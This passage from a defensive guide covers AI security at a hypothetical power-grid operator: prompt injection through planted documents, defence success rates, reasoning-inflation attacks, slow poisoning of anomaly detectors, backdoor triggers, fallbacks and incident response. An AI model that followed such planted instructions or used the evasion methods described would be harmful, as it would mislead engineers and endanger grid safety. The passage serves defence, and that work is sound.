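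With a detector that gave two or three false alarms a year, the average error rose from about 46 kW to 108 kW. With a different kind of detector that gave four or five false alarms a month, it rose to 225 kW, so more frequent alarms don't guarantee better protection. The researchers had already retrained both models on examples of such attacks. Compared with a standard method, their best method reduced the error relative to the size of the tampering by only about 10%.

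### Checks against physical laws

Physical laws link some sensor readings, so altering one reading can make it inconsistent with the others. If a transformer's load doubles on a mild day while its oil appears to cool, at least one reading is probably wrong. An attacker who wants to hide a fault from the fault predictor therefore has to falsify the load, the oil temperature and perhaps the readings from neighbouring equipment.

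These laws can also expose a model's own mistakes. Some researchers train neural networks to predict voltages because running a network is faster than solving the power-flow equations. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, searched for conditions under which such a network predicts voltages wrongly on a 14-node test grid. In 64 of 90 searches, Parker found a case where the network predicted an acceptable voltage, at least 94% of normal, but the equations gave 90% or less. Most of these cases differed from a training example in only one or two inputs. In one case, changing a single voltage setting by 4% of its normal value was enough to cause the error.

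The inputs in Parker's cases describe conditions that the grid could really be in, not false readings, but the network's predictions for them are wrong. Solving the equations before acting on a prediction would catch these errors but lose some of the speed that makes the network attractive. An operator could save time by solving them only when a prediction is close to a limit or would lead to a major decision, though the worst errors may then occur in cases that nobody checks.

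The equations use the same readings as the network, so they can't detect false readings that are consistent with one another. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), methods that fool image-recognition models often fail against AI detectors on a power grid, because the altered readings also have to obey physical laws. But an attacker can start with false readings that pass the residual test and adjust them until they get past the AI detector too. A few meters that the attacker can't reach are therefore a stronger defence than a second detector that relies on the same meters as the first.

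### Hidden instructions and false facts in documents

The language-model assistant's live inputs are mostly documents. When an engineer asks a question, a search program finds the most relevant passages in the operator's collection and adds them to the question. The model may then follow an instruction hidden in one of those passages.

An attacker can exploit this without logging in to the assistant. For example, they could add a sentence to a vendor's notice telling the assistant to leave out a safety warning, then wait until an engineer's question brings up that notice. When the search program returns five passages, one planted page among 20,000 can be enough if it covers the right subject.

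A planted document can mislead the assistant without containing hidden instructions. If an altered manual lists two switching steps in the wrong order, the assistant will probably repeat the mistake, and a filter that looks for hidden instructions would not catch it.

*NetInjectBench* (2026) measured how often hidden instructions succeed against AI agents that manage computer networks, a job fairly similar to the assistant's. The agents used small language models that anyone can download. The paper tested each defence against about 240 attacks, and the table shows the share that led to an unsafe action.

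| Defence | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 82.5% |
| A safety rule in the prompt | 25.6% |
| A safety reminder in the prompt | 21.7% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 18.3% |
| A second check by a language model | 10.0% |
| A fixed list of permitted actions | 5.0% |

The fixed list, the simplest defence, worked best. The effectiveness of the others depended heavily on the model, so a defence that works for one model may not work for another. Even with the second check, one model took an unsafe action in nearly 29% of attacks.

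The strongest commercial models are much harder to fool. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for its successor, Opus 5, across 129 test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who made 15 attempts still succeeded 2% of the time. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external test of this kind.

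A developer reported these results for its own products, but the improvement is large. The invented operator can't benefit from it because its assistant runs on site, and the Claude models run only on outside machines. Using a model that may be easier to fool still seems reasonable while the assistant has so few permissions, but the case for it would be weaker if the assistant could operate breakers.

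A low success rate per attempt can also be misleading if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose each planted notice has a 0.5% chance of working, and the attacker plants 200 with different wording. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. The operator therefore has to limit how many documents an outsider can add to the collection.

### Approved documents and confirmation outside the model

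The assistant searches only a collection of approved documents. Before a new document enters the collection, a program converts it to plain text so that the reviewer sees all the text the model will receive, including white text on a white page. For a new edition of a manual, the reviewer sees only the passages that differ from the previous edition, because a 600-page manual is too long to reread carefully each time.

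Review may delay an urgent safety notice, but engineers can read the notice themselves in the meantime. A reviewer may also miss a wrong but plausible figure, or approve a manual that an attacker altered at the manufacturer. For the few pages that cover dangerous steps, the operator checks the figures with the manufacturer by calling a phone number it already had.

Automatic filters can look for hidden instructions, but they may block too much. In an experiment with the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, *AutoDojo* (2026) found that one filter stopped every attack in a fixed set but reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. New attacks designed to get past the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time. An operator would probably switch off a filter that made the model fail at almost half of its ordinary tasks.

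Precise requests make attacks less likely to succeed, at no extra cost. In AutoDojo's tests of a banking assistant without defences, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open, and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. The operator's engineers therefore ask the assistant for the steps to take a named line out of service, rather than asking it to do whatever a maintenance ticket says.

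The operator also confirms consequential steps outside the model. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested a program that, like the operator's gateway, enforces an agent's permissions outside the language model. Attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time on average, and 2.6% when the researchers adapted them to the defence. They caution that their adapted attack was weak, so a determined attacker might do better. The program also cut the share of tasks completed in the messaging test from 47.5% to 20.8%, and the protected agents needed about 15 times as many calls to the model.

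The assistant is allowed to draft switching plans, but its permissions can't show whether a plan is correct or safe. The operator's rule-checking program therefore compares each draft with the control room's own network diagram and breaker positions, which the assistant can't edit. The engineer who approves the plan checks the critical steps against a master copy of the manual, kept separately from the assistant's document collection. If the engineer and the assistant relied on the same copy, an altered page could mislead them both.

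These checks have gaps too. The program enforces only the rules someone thought to write, and a tired engineer may not check the master copy. False meter readings could also lead both the program and the engineer to treat a live line as dead. The crew's voltage test at the line doesn't depend on the documents or the control room's data, so the operator requires it even when every screen shows that the line is dead.

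## Keeping the service running when the AI is unavailable

The invented operator's own protections can take its AI offline. The server does not load a model whose hash has changed, and the weather check rejects a file with an impossible temperature. In either case, the planners must decide without a forecast which power stations to have ready the next day. An attack, an accident or a supplier's decision can also leave them without a forecast.

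### How an AI system becomes unavailable

Keeping a second copy of the model on another server can keep the service running, depending on what caused the failure.

| Cause | Example | Does an identical second copy help? |
|---|---|---|
| Flood of requests | A hijacked account sends the assistant thousands of questions | Only if the flood can't reach it |
| Inputs that consume excessive computation | A planted document makes the assistant reason for many minutes | No, because it reads the same document |
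| Faulty update | A new software library crashes the forecaster | Only if it still runs the old version |
| Cloud outage | The provider's login service fails | Only if it runs somewhere else |
| Physical destruction | A fire burns out the server room | Only if it is in another building |
| Withdrawal by a supplier | A vendor closes or cancels a licence | Not if it needs the same licence |

A flood of requests uses up a server's capacity. Suppose the assistant can answer 10 questions a minute. Engineers ask 2, and a hijacked account sends another 98. If the server picks questions at random, it answers only a tenth of them, so most of the engineers' questions go unanswered. If the gateway limits every account to 3 questions a minute, the total falls to 5 and the server can answer them all. An attacker with many accounts could still overload the server, so the operator also reserves some capacity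 for the control room.

Other attacks need only a few requests, because each request takes a lot of computation. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tried this on reasoning models, language models that work through intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers planted decoy puzzles in text that the models would retrieve while answering a question. The models worked on the puzzles too, and still answered the user's question correctly. In the worst cases, they produced 18 times as much reasoning as usual on one set of questions and 46 times on another.

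If the assistant normally takes 20 seconds to answer and the time grows in proportion, those increases would mean waits of 6 minutes and about 15 minutes. Checking the answers wouldn't reveal the attack, because the answers are still correct. The operator therefore limits how long the assistant may work on any one question. An engineer whose question hits the limit has to look in the manual, but the server stays available to everyone else. The forecaster is much less vulnerable to this attack, since it does nearly the same amount of calculation whatever the weather.

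### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

The best-known recent common-cause failure came from Falcon, a CrowdStrike security program that monitors computers for signs of intrusion. It involved neither an attack nor an AI model. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine.

Early on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent its customers a small file describing suspicious behaviour for its Falcon security software to detect. According to the company's root-cause analysis, the file required Falcon to check 21 values, but the surrounding code supplied only 20. Falcon tried to read the missing value from memory outside the list, and Windows crashed. Earlier files had accepted anything in the 21st position, so the company's tests had never exposed the mismatch.

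CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then the file had crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. This was less than 1% of the total, but many of them belonged to organisations that provide essential services. Airlines grounded flights, hospitals postponed appointments and operations, and banks, broadcasters and some emergency call centres lost systems.

Recovery was slow because many machines crashed again each time they started, so nobody could repair them over the network. A technician had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, the technician also needed its recovery key, which was inaccessible if the only copy was on another crashed machine. CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the affected program's Windows installations were back online by 25 July. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over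 five days.

If 300 machines crashed at the invented operator and five technicians each needed 15 minutes per machine, the same work would take 300 × 15 / 5 = 900 minutes, or 15 hours, plus travel time to remote substations.

Some CrowdStrike customers had stayed one version behind to avoid this kind of accident. This didn't protect them, because the setting delayed new versions of the program but not the files that defined what it looked for. The invented operator therefore applies its one-week wait to models, settings and data files as well as software. It also updates the spare forecasting server a week after the main one, so that a bad update can't stop both on the same day. An urgent security fix may have to be installed on both servers sooner, and planners then keep the manual method ready.

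### Losing a data centre or a supplier

Cloud providers can move work from a broken machine to a healthy one within minutes. This doesn't help if the failure is in something all the machines share, such as the login system or the link to the customer. Buildings a few kilometres apart give good protection against a fire but much less against a regional power cut or a war. An operator that pays for a second cloud site should therefore check what the two sites have in common.

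A supplier can also withdraw a product while all the machines still work. The supplier may go bankrupt, fall under sanctions or decide that the product isn't worth maintaining. A hosted model then stops on the day access ends, but a model on the operator's own server can keep running unless it has to contact the supplier to renew its licence.

Few industrial companies could operate for long without their main automation vendor. The SANS Institute, which trains and certifies security staff, asked 696 practitioners what would happen if that vendor disappeared tomorrow. Hinton (2026), in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?*, reports that 10% said they could operate indefinitely, while 58% said they would shut down or be unable to operate within a year. Changing vendors would take one to three years for 42% and three to five years for another 28%.

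These answers are about the suppliers of whole control systems. An AI model should be far easier to replace, provided the operator has kept it advisory. The operator trained its own forecaster, so the main outside company it relies on for forecasting is its weather supplier. For the fault predictor, the operator asks the vendor for a licence that works offline and for escrow, in which a third party holds the model's files and documentation and releases them if the vendor closes. Escrow gives the operator a working copy of the model but doesn't provide anyone to fix it.

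### Why spare copies help less than they seem to

Availability figures for single components can be misleading, because a forecast needs all the components to work at once. Suppose the weather feed, the network link, the server and the forecasting software each work 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, all four work at once about 99.6% of the time (0.999⁴). The operator therefore has no forecast for about 35 of the 8,760 hours in a year, although each component is down for less than nine hours.

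Spare copies reduce downtime. With two forecasting servers that each work 99% of the time, the operator loses the forecast only when both are down. If they fail independently, this happens for about 0.9 hours a year (0.01² × 8,760 hours), compared with about 88 hours for a single server.

But two copies of the same system rarely fail independently. They may run the same software, use the same electricity supply and have the same administrator. Suppose 10% of each server's downtime comes from causes that stop both:

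- Shared failures: 0.1 × 0.01 × 8,760 = 8.8 hours
- Separate failures that happen to overlap: 0.009² × 8,760 = 0.7 hours

Total downtime is about 9.5 hours, more than ten times what it would be if the servers failed independently. The second server is still worth having because it cuts downtime by almost 90%. A third identical server would save less than another hour, because it wouldn't prevent the 8.8 hours of downtime from shared failures.

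It makes more sense to spend the money on a backup that works differently. If the second system is also available 99% of the time but shares only 1% of its failures with the first, the total falls to about 1.7 hours. Nobody can accurately measure the share of common failures for one small system, so the calculation is more useful for comparing designs than for predicting hours of downtime. It also weights all hours equally, although the forecaster matters most on cold evenings, when storms may also cut links and power.

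A backup can fail from the same fault as the system it replaces, as FirstEnergy's backup alarm server did in 2003. A person with a table of demand on past days is the backup least likely to fail in the same way as the demand forecaster.

### Designing the forecaster's fallback

Staff need a signal to start using the fallback. The invented operator treats a lack of output from its software as a failure, which FirstEnergy's staff did not do in 2003. The planners' screen shows a forecast only if it is dated today, and otherwise stays blank. If it still showed yesterday's forecast, planners might schedule 1,600 MW, enough for a 5 °C evening, when the temperature was about to fall to −5 °C and customers would need 2,000 MW.

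The planners must finish the schedule by noon. A manual forecast takes 45 minutes and they want 30 minutes to check it, so the latest safe time to start is 10:45. The operator sets the trigger for the manual forecast a little earlier.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | The forecaster starts |
| 10:00 | The forecast is due |
| 10:30 | If no valid forecast has arrived, a planner starts the manual method |
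| 11:15 | A second planner checks the result |
| 12:00 | The planners complete the schedule |

Engineers can look for the fault in the meantime, but the planner doesn't wait for them. People repairing a system tend to think they are almost finished, so the fallback starts at a fixed trigger that doesn't depend on their judgement. The shift supervisor can also start it earlier if the forecast arrives but looks wrong.

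In the manual method, the planner looks up three past working days with nearly the same temperature as tomorrow and corrects each day's figure by 40 MW per degree of difference. For a −5 °C evening, the calculation might look like this.

| Past evening | Recorded demand | Correction | Corrected demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 °C | 1,975 MW | +40 MW | 2,015 MW |
| −6 °C | 2,025 MW | −40 MW | 1,985 MW |
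| −3 °C | 1,940 MW | +80 MW | 2,020 MW |

The average is about 2,007 MW. This method is less accurate than the forecasting model, especially on holidays and in rare weather. If its average error is 80 MW and the model's is 40 MW, planners might keep an extra 40 MW in reserve for three hours each evening. At $200 per MWh, that costs 40 MW × 3 h × $200/MWh = $24,000 an evening, which is tolerable for a week but would be a poor arrangement for a whole year.

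The fallback should depend on as little of the failed system as possible. The planner uses a table built from the billing department's records rather than the forecaster's, which an intruder may have altered. The operator keeps one copy on a laptop that is normally disconnected and another on paper, and updates both every month to reflect growth in demand.

Staff also need a rule for when to resume using the AI. The repaired forecaster runs alongside the manual method for three days before planners rely on it again, which keeps them from switching back and forth during an intermittent fault.

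### Whether staff can still do it by hand

A written fallback plan is useful only if somebody knows how to carry it out, and many industrial companies don't know whether they could. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that only 15% of practitioners in the SANS survey thought they were fully able to keep critical operations going by hand beyond 48 hours. About a third (34%) thought they could do so in part, and 40% didn't know whether they could.

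The survey question was about losing the central control system, which is much harder to cope with than losing an advisory model, so a utility that could run for a week without SCADA could almost certainly run without a demand forecaster. But the large share of "don't know" answers suggests that many companies have never tried. Seven security vendors sponsored the survey, according to Hinton, and several of them sell tools for monitoring industrial networks.

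Outages can last much longer than the 48 hours in the question. Hinton reports that 31% of ransomware incidents in the survey put a facility or system out of action for 8 to 30 days, and 11% for one to three months. One planner can keep producing forecasts by hand for two days, but a month requires several people who can take turns.

Managers may overestimate what their staff can do. In a separate SANS survey of senior executives, everyone who answered expected production to continue if attackers fully compromised the office network, and 62% were counting on manual controls for a time. SANS asked the two groups different questions and didn't state how many executives replied, so the gap between their answers is weak evidence at best. The executives' drills are a better reason for doubt, because only 58% required plant managers and frontline operators to take part, compared with 83% for the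 office security team.

The water sector looks better prepared. In an undated survey, the SANS Institute found that 61% of water facilities had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually, while 39% could not or were unsure. The 61% figure is not tied to a 48-hour outage, so some of those facilities might manage only a short one.

Organisations that practise recovery are more confident about it. Of those that tested their resilience plans at least once a year and fully included OT in their recovery planning, 46% expected to restore their most critical facility within a day, compared with 27% of all respondents. The previous year's survey, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), found that organisations whose drills involved frontline technicians were almost 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness. These are the organisations' own estimates, and well-run companies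 may simply do more drills. Still, a company is unlikely to find a missing password or an outdated table without trying the procedure.

Muncaster (2026), in *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, reports that SANS recommends testing at least once a year with the operators who would run manual mode. The invented operator does more, because its manual method is easy to practise.

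- Each of its eight planners makes one manual forecast a month, and a supervisor records the time taken and the error.
- Twice a year, without warning, the supervisor hides the model's forecast from the whole shift. The model keeps running in the background, and the supervisor steps in if the manual forecast differs from it by more than 150 MW.
- Once a year, the planners work without the model for five days in a row. They do this in spring, when a bad forecast does little harm.

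The five-day drill is the most likely to show that everyone depends on one person. In the SANS survey, 68% of respondents said losing one or two key people would delay their response to an incident or put it at severe risk. The operator therefore leaves its best planner out of one drill a year.

### Operating in isolation

Sometimes the operator has to cut the connections itself. If attackers are in the office network, or a conflict makes an attack likely, isolating the plant can keep attackers away from the equipment. Governments have started asking operators to prepare for this under the name CI Fortify.

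The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *CI Fortify* (2025) encourages operators to be able to isolate vital OT and its supporting systems for three months while maintaining critical services, and to be able to rebuild those systems quickly. CISA started its own version on 5 May 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), operators should assume that telecommunications, the internet and vendors may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have access to the plant's systems. The law firm notes that CI Fortify isn't binding but expects it to be hard to ignore after an incident.

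On 28 July 2026, the two agencies and their partners published joint advice on how to isolate a plant. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) tells operators to start with the minimum set of systems that the critical service needs. They should then identify critical customers, such as other essential services and military sites, and set a delivery target for them, for instance in megawatts. Next, they should map every connection, including cloud services and vendors' remote access, and build points where they can disconnect.

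None of the invented operator's three AI systems belongs in the minimum set, because each has a fallback. The delivery target also allows the fallback to be less accurate. If critical customers need 300 MW and total demand one evening is 2,000 MW, an operator relying on a forecast that is 200 MW too low would still have 1,800 MW, six times what those customers need, provided it can cut off other customers separately.

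The agencies give an example of a gradual plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company. The right-hand column applies it to the invented operator.

| Step in the agencies' plan | Effect on the operator's AI systems |
|---|---|
| 1. Block remote workers from OT | Engineers have to come in to repair the fault predictor |
| 2. Block remote access from the company's own premises | They have to work at the plant's own machines |
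| 3. Cut all links between OT and other networks | The forecaster loses its weather data and the assistant gets no more grid data |
| 4. Cut lower-priority links to other OT networks | Little direct effect, but planners may have to phone neighbouring utilities |
| 5. Isolate the vital systems completely | The fault predictor loses its readings, and crews rely on scheduled inspections |

The operator decides beforehand what will trigger each step. A stolen vendor password might trigger the first two, and an intruder in the office network might trigger the third. Without such triggers, managers would have to weigh the disruption against an uncertain threat on the spot. Isolating the equipment costs money if the threat turns out to be nothing, but if managers wait too long, the attacker may already be inside the part of the network they isolate.

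The similar-day method needs tomorrow's temperature, which is a problem at step 3 because isolation cuts network connections. If planners used today's temperature instead and it typically changed by 3 °C from one evening to the next, they would typically be wrong by 3 × 40 = 120 MW. Covering that from reserves would cost $72,000 an evening, or about $6.5 million over three months. People can still bring information into the isolated system if they check it, so a planner can listen to the weather forecast on the radio and type in the forecast temperature.

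Hidden dependencies are harder to deal with. The guidance lists shared storage, login systems, certificates and clocks among the services that plants often get from the office or the internet. If the plant's servers lost their common clock and their times drifted apart, the operator's 15-minute tokens might stop working, and staff could lose access to equipment that still worked. The agencies recommend testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing them one at a time may miss these dependencies. They also recommend keeping a paper copy of the plan.

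Long isolation also creates risks. Software misses security updates, outside experts can see less of what is happening, and staff start bringing in files on USB sticks, which may be infected. The operator reduces this last risk for the AI systems by not updating any model during isolation, because running an outdated forecasting model, or none at all, is safer than installing one from a USB stick.

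### Does the fallback cancel the savings?

Maintaining a second forecasting method costs the operator a small fraction of what the AI saves. Monthly practice takes 8 × 12 × 0.75 = 72 hours a year, and the two surprise drills might take another 64, which comes to $13,600 at $100 an hour. Keeping the tables up to date might cost $20,000, and five spring days of slightly worse forecasts perhaps another $20,000. The model's greater accuracy saves $24,000 an evening, or $2.4 million over 100 cold evenings, so the fallback uses up little more than 2% of the savings.

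The objection is stronger when the savings come from employing fewer people. Muncaster reports that a third of the organisations in the SANS survey are deploying AI or automation tools to make up for staff shortages. Suppose the invented operator's engineers write ten switching plans a week, each taking three hours by hand or one hour with the assistant. If the operator cuts the time set aside for the plans from 30 hours a week to 10 and the assistant then fails, the engineers can write only three plans a week.

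That may be enough for a while. If four of the ten plans are urgent, they take 12 hours, and the engineers can finish them with two hours of overtime. The other six wait, and after a month the backlog is 24 jobs. The operator could keep most of the savings, though probably not all, by training a few engineers from other teams to write plans. It should include the cost of that training when it decides whether to buy the assistant.

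For some uses, no simpler method can fully replace the AI. Suppose a model that adjusts voltages every few seconds lets a line carry 140 MW instead of 120 MW. While customers need only 110 MW, the operator can return to fixed settings if the model fails, without interrupting supply. If the operator connects new customers and total demand rises to 130 MW, fixed settings can no longer meet it, even though the written fallback procedure has not changed. The operator must then build more capacity or accept cutting off 10 MW of demand whenever the model fails.

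## Detecting tampering and restoring the system

The invented operator's planners can work for weeks without the forecaster, but someone must first notice that it has been tampered with. A tampered forecaster may deliver its forecast on time, from a model whose hash matches, even though the forecast is 200 MW too low. To catch this, staff need a record of what the AI systems did and a standard to compare it with.

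### What to record

CISA and its partners advise operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. The hypothetical operator also records which model and data produced each output. Its log entry for one day's forecast has six parts.

| Part | Example | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 10:00 on 14 January | Which decisions came after the tampering |
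| Inputs | The weather file and recent demand readings | Whether somebody falsified the live data |
| Output | 24 hourly forecasts, the highest 2,004 MW | How wrong the forecast was |
| Model version | Hash of the weights and settings | Whether this was the approved model |
| Data version | Newest hash in the demand records at the last retraining | What the model had learned from |
| Identities | The forecaster's account and the planner who used the forecast | Who or what acted |

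For the assistant, the entry also includes the system prompt and every passage the search program retrieved.

Complete inputs take up little storage. If each of the 400 transformers sends ten 8-byte readings a minute, a year's readings fill about 17 gigabytes. The operator keeps everything for five years because an attacker may be patient and the forecaster is trained on records up to three years old.

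The entries go to the separate log server, in an append-only record like the one for the demand data. An intruder who takes over the forecaster's server can't change past entries, but can send false ones from then on or stop sending any. The weather gateway logs the same file independently, so comparing the two records can expose a false entry. Each system also sends a short entry every minute, even when it has nothing to report, and the control room gets an alarm if none arrives for five minutes.

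### Reference tests and a model that doesn't learn

Each time the forecaster is retrained, its predictions for 20 past days no longer match the approved ones, so staff have to approve a new set. If the new training data was poisoned, they may approve wrong predictions as the new standard.

Suppose staff accept a new version of the model if its forecast for a standard evening at −5 °C is within 10 MW of the previous month's. An attacker who lowers the forecast by 8 MW a month passes this check every time, and after 25 months the forecast is 200 MW too low. If staff also compare each version with the one from a year earlier, they find that the forecast has fallen by 96 MW, when new heat pumps should have raised it by 24 MW.

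The operator can also check the forecaster against the toy model that already runs alongside it. The toy model is never retrained automatically, and planners adjust it by hand once a year for growth they can document, so poisoned records can't change it. Because it is less accurate than the forecaster, the average gap between the two over several weeks is more informative than the gap on any one evening.

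The other two systems need different tests. Engineers run the fault predictor on readings from transformers that failed in the past and check that it still flags them. The assistant answers the same 50 questions every month, and an engineer marks the answers because the wording varies even when the steps are right. None of these tests is likely to reveal a backdoor.

### Statistical monitoring

In CISA's example of a model that recommends maintenance, staff use statistical process control, a factory method for spotting values outside the normal range. The usual limit is three standard deviations from the average. If the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 50 MW, the limit is 150 MW. If an attacker lowered the forecast by 200 MW, the error would exceed the limit on most evenings. With a 20 MW reduction, it would do so about one evening in 200, not much more often than the one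 in 370 expected by chance.

A monitor can detect smaller shifts by averaging errors over many evenings, because random errors mostly cancel out. Over 57 evenings, the average has a standard deviation of 50/√57, or 6.6 MW. A steady shift of 20 MW is three times that, so it triggers the alarm. By then the attack has cost 57 × $12,000 = $684,000, about a fifth of what it would cost over 300 evenings. The calculation assumes that each evening's error is independent of the others. A long cold spell can push errors in one direction for weeks, so a real monitor would take longer to detect the shift or raise more false alarms.

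As in the tests for freezing rain, the operator measures these errors against the billing department's records, in case the intruder has lowered the recorded demand too.

The NSA and its partners also recommend monitoring inputs by comparing the distribution of new data with that of the training data. A program that counts repeated values might detect the trigger in the earlier backdoor example, three successive temperatures of exactly 7.77 °C, even though each reading is ordinary on its own.

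### Why speed doesn't separate drift from attack

According to the same guidance, from May 2025, gradual change is more likely to be drift, and sudden, large change is more likely to be poisoning, because attackers often want large effects quickly.

The rule is unreliable in both directions. One of the guidance's examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which would change every value overnight. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026), which covers high-speed grid measurements, describes drift as either gradual or abrupt. At the invented operator, a factory closure could cut demand by 50 MW in a day.

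A patient attacker can defeat the rule, as Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) showed in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, using data from the SWaT water-treatment plant. Their detector was a neural network that learned to reproduce normal readings and raised an alarm when real readings differed too much from its reproduction. It was retrained periodically on new readings that had caused no alarm, so that it could keep up with drift.

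In a simulation, an attacker controlled one sensor and knew everything about the detector. Each false reading was close enough to normal to avoid an alarm, so it entered the training data and slightly widened the range of readings the detector accepted. Eventually the attacker could report that a full tank was nearly empty without triggering an alarm, and the plant would then overfill the tank.

When the detector examined two readings at a time, the researchers' simpler method worked for all seven attacks they tried and needed 1 to 11 batches of false data. When the detector examined 30 at a time, the method worked for six of the seven and needed 5 to 39 batches. The longer window lowered the detector's overall score by only 2% to 4%. A stricter alarm threshold also helped, and on the SWaT data the researchers could tighten it considerably before false alarms appeared.

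Ten months earlier, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) had reported in *Can't Boil This Frog* that such a detector resisted poisoning for all ten attacks they tried on data from the same plant. A detector that withstands current poisoning methods may therefore fail against later ones. However, a real attacker would know less than the simulated one. The researchers also point out that a long campaign gives people more time to notice it, and that genuine drift can undo the poisoning.

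In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) gradually corrupted the sensor readings of simulated walking robots. Detectors treated the corruption as normal variation if it changed slowly enough, but usually reacted quickly once it passed a certain rate. They all missed corruption that swung up and down around zero, however large the swings. One robot fell over about 25 steps after the corruption began, while its detector needed about 50 steps of data. All the detectors relied on one signal, the error of a model that predicted the next reading, so a grid operator with independent meters should do better. The robot's fall is still a reason to give any fast-acting controller fixed limits, because an alarm may come too late.

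Genuine drift can also hide an attack. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2025) points out that readings mix old and new patterns during a transition, which makes a real anomaly hard to recognise. According to *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020), an attacker can use such a period to feed in data that contradicts the real change. Suppose heat pumps add 2 MW a month to the winter peak, and an intruder lowers new records by a further 2 MW each month. The records then show no change for a drift alarm to detect, and after a year the forecast is 24 MW too low.

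Drift alarms are poor evidence of poisoning. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested a drift detector on models for networks of connected devices and found no clear overlap between its alarms and the training examples with falsified labels.

Whether something outside the data explains a change matters more than how fast the data changed. The explanation could be applications to connect heat pumps, a factory's closure notice or a logged software update. The hypothetical operator investigates every change it can't explain, and the speed of the change determines only how soon. It looks at abrupt changes within the hour, because they can do more damage per day, and gradual ones within the week.

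### Four false alarms a day

Suppose the operator checks each of 400 transformers' readings for tampering once a day, which makes 146,000 checks a year. If 1% of the checks on untampered readings raise an alarm, staff get about 1,460 false alarms a year, or four a day. If there are two real cases a year and the check detects 90% of them, it finds 1.8 a year on average, so only about one alarm in 800 is real.

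CISA and its partners ask operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real cases. Four alarms a day at 15 minutes each take an hour, which is manageable. But an engineer who has closed 700 false alarms in a row is unlikely to examine the next alarm carefully.

A second check on the flagged transformers greatly changes the result. A crew could compare the reported temperature with the dial thermometer on the transformer. Suppose this check also has a 1% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, and its errors are independent of the first check's.

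| | One check | Both checks must agree |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms a year | 1,460 | 14.6 |
| Real cases found, out of two | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 800 | 1 in 10 |

With the second check, the operator misses a real case about once every two and a half years, compared with once every five without it. The benefit also depends heavily on the two checks being independent. If half the false alarms come from something that confuses both checks, such as a heatwave, about 730 false alarms pass the second check and only one in 450 of the remaining alarms is real.

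The operator could instead respond when either check raises an alarm. Running both on every transformer would find 99% of real cases but produce about 2,900 false alarms. Slow poisoning would also be harder, because the attacker would have to retrain both detectors at once. On artificial data, Kravchik and colleagues needed 8 batches to poison a detector with a short window and 5 to poison one with a long window, but 62 when either detector could raise the alarm.

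The two checks should also work differently. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied attackers who have to get malicious software past both a classifier and a separate program that sends the most unusual files to a human analyst. The paper reports cases where an attack that worked on the classifier did not work well on the second program.

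Another option is to check weekly, which would produce 208 false alarms a year. About one alarm in 117 would be real, provided the tampering lasts long enough for a weekly check to catch it. Weekly checks would suit the fault predictor, whose errors take weeks or months to do harm, but would be too slow for the forecaster.

### The response, in order

CISA and its partners want incident response plans to include steps for when an AI system is attacked or fails. The hypothetical operator's plan has seven such steps.

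1. Move to the fallback. Planners forecast by hand from that day, which stops the harm and gives everyone else time. It costs about $24,000 an evening, so the supervisor can act on a suspicion.
2. Preserve the evidence. Staff disconnect the server from the network but leave it switched on, because its memory may hold the only copy of the intruder's program. They copy the memory, disk, weights and logs, and record the hash of each copy.
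3. Withdraw credentials. Staff cancel every password, token and key the intruder could have reached, all at the same time. An intruder who loses one account may otherwise use a second to create a third.
4. Find the last data and model that staff can trust.
5. Restore that model, or retrain it on data they have cleaned.
6. Test the result against records the intruder couldn't alter, especially for cold evenings and storms.
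7. Return to service in stages.

If the intruder is deleting files or sending commands, step 3 comes before step 2, even though some evidence may be lost.

The last step takes longer after tampering than after a crash. Running the forecaster alongside the manual method for three days may show that a repaired server works, but a 20 MW shift in its forecasts could go unnoticed for weeks. After tampering, the forecaster therefore runs for a month without planners relying on it. For another month, planners use its forecasts but ask a colleague to check any that differ from the manual forecast by more than 100 MW.

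### Finding the last trusted version

Suppose an alarm in early March leads investigators to two stolen accounts, a planner's and a data manager's, which together could be used to approve changes to old demand records. The first suspicious login in the logs was on 9 October, but this date is only a starting point because the intruder may have had access earlier.

To find the first bad copy of the demand records, staff compare saved copies with the generation records, which nobody has tampered with. With 24 monthly copies, they test one in the middle, then one in the middle of whichever half must contain the first bad copy, and so on. Five comparisons are enough, provided that the false records stayed in place once the intruder had added them.

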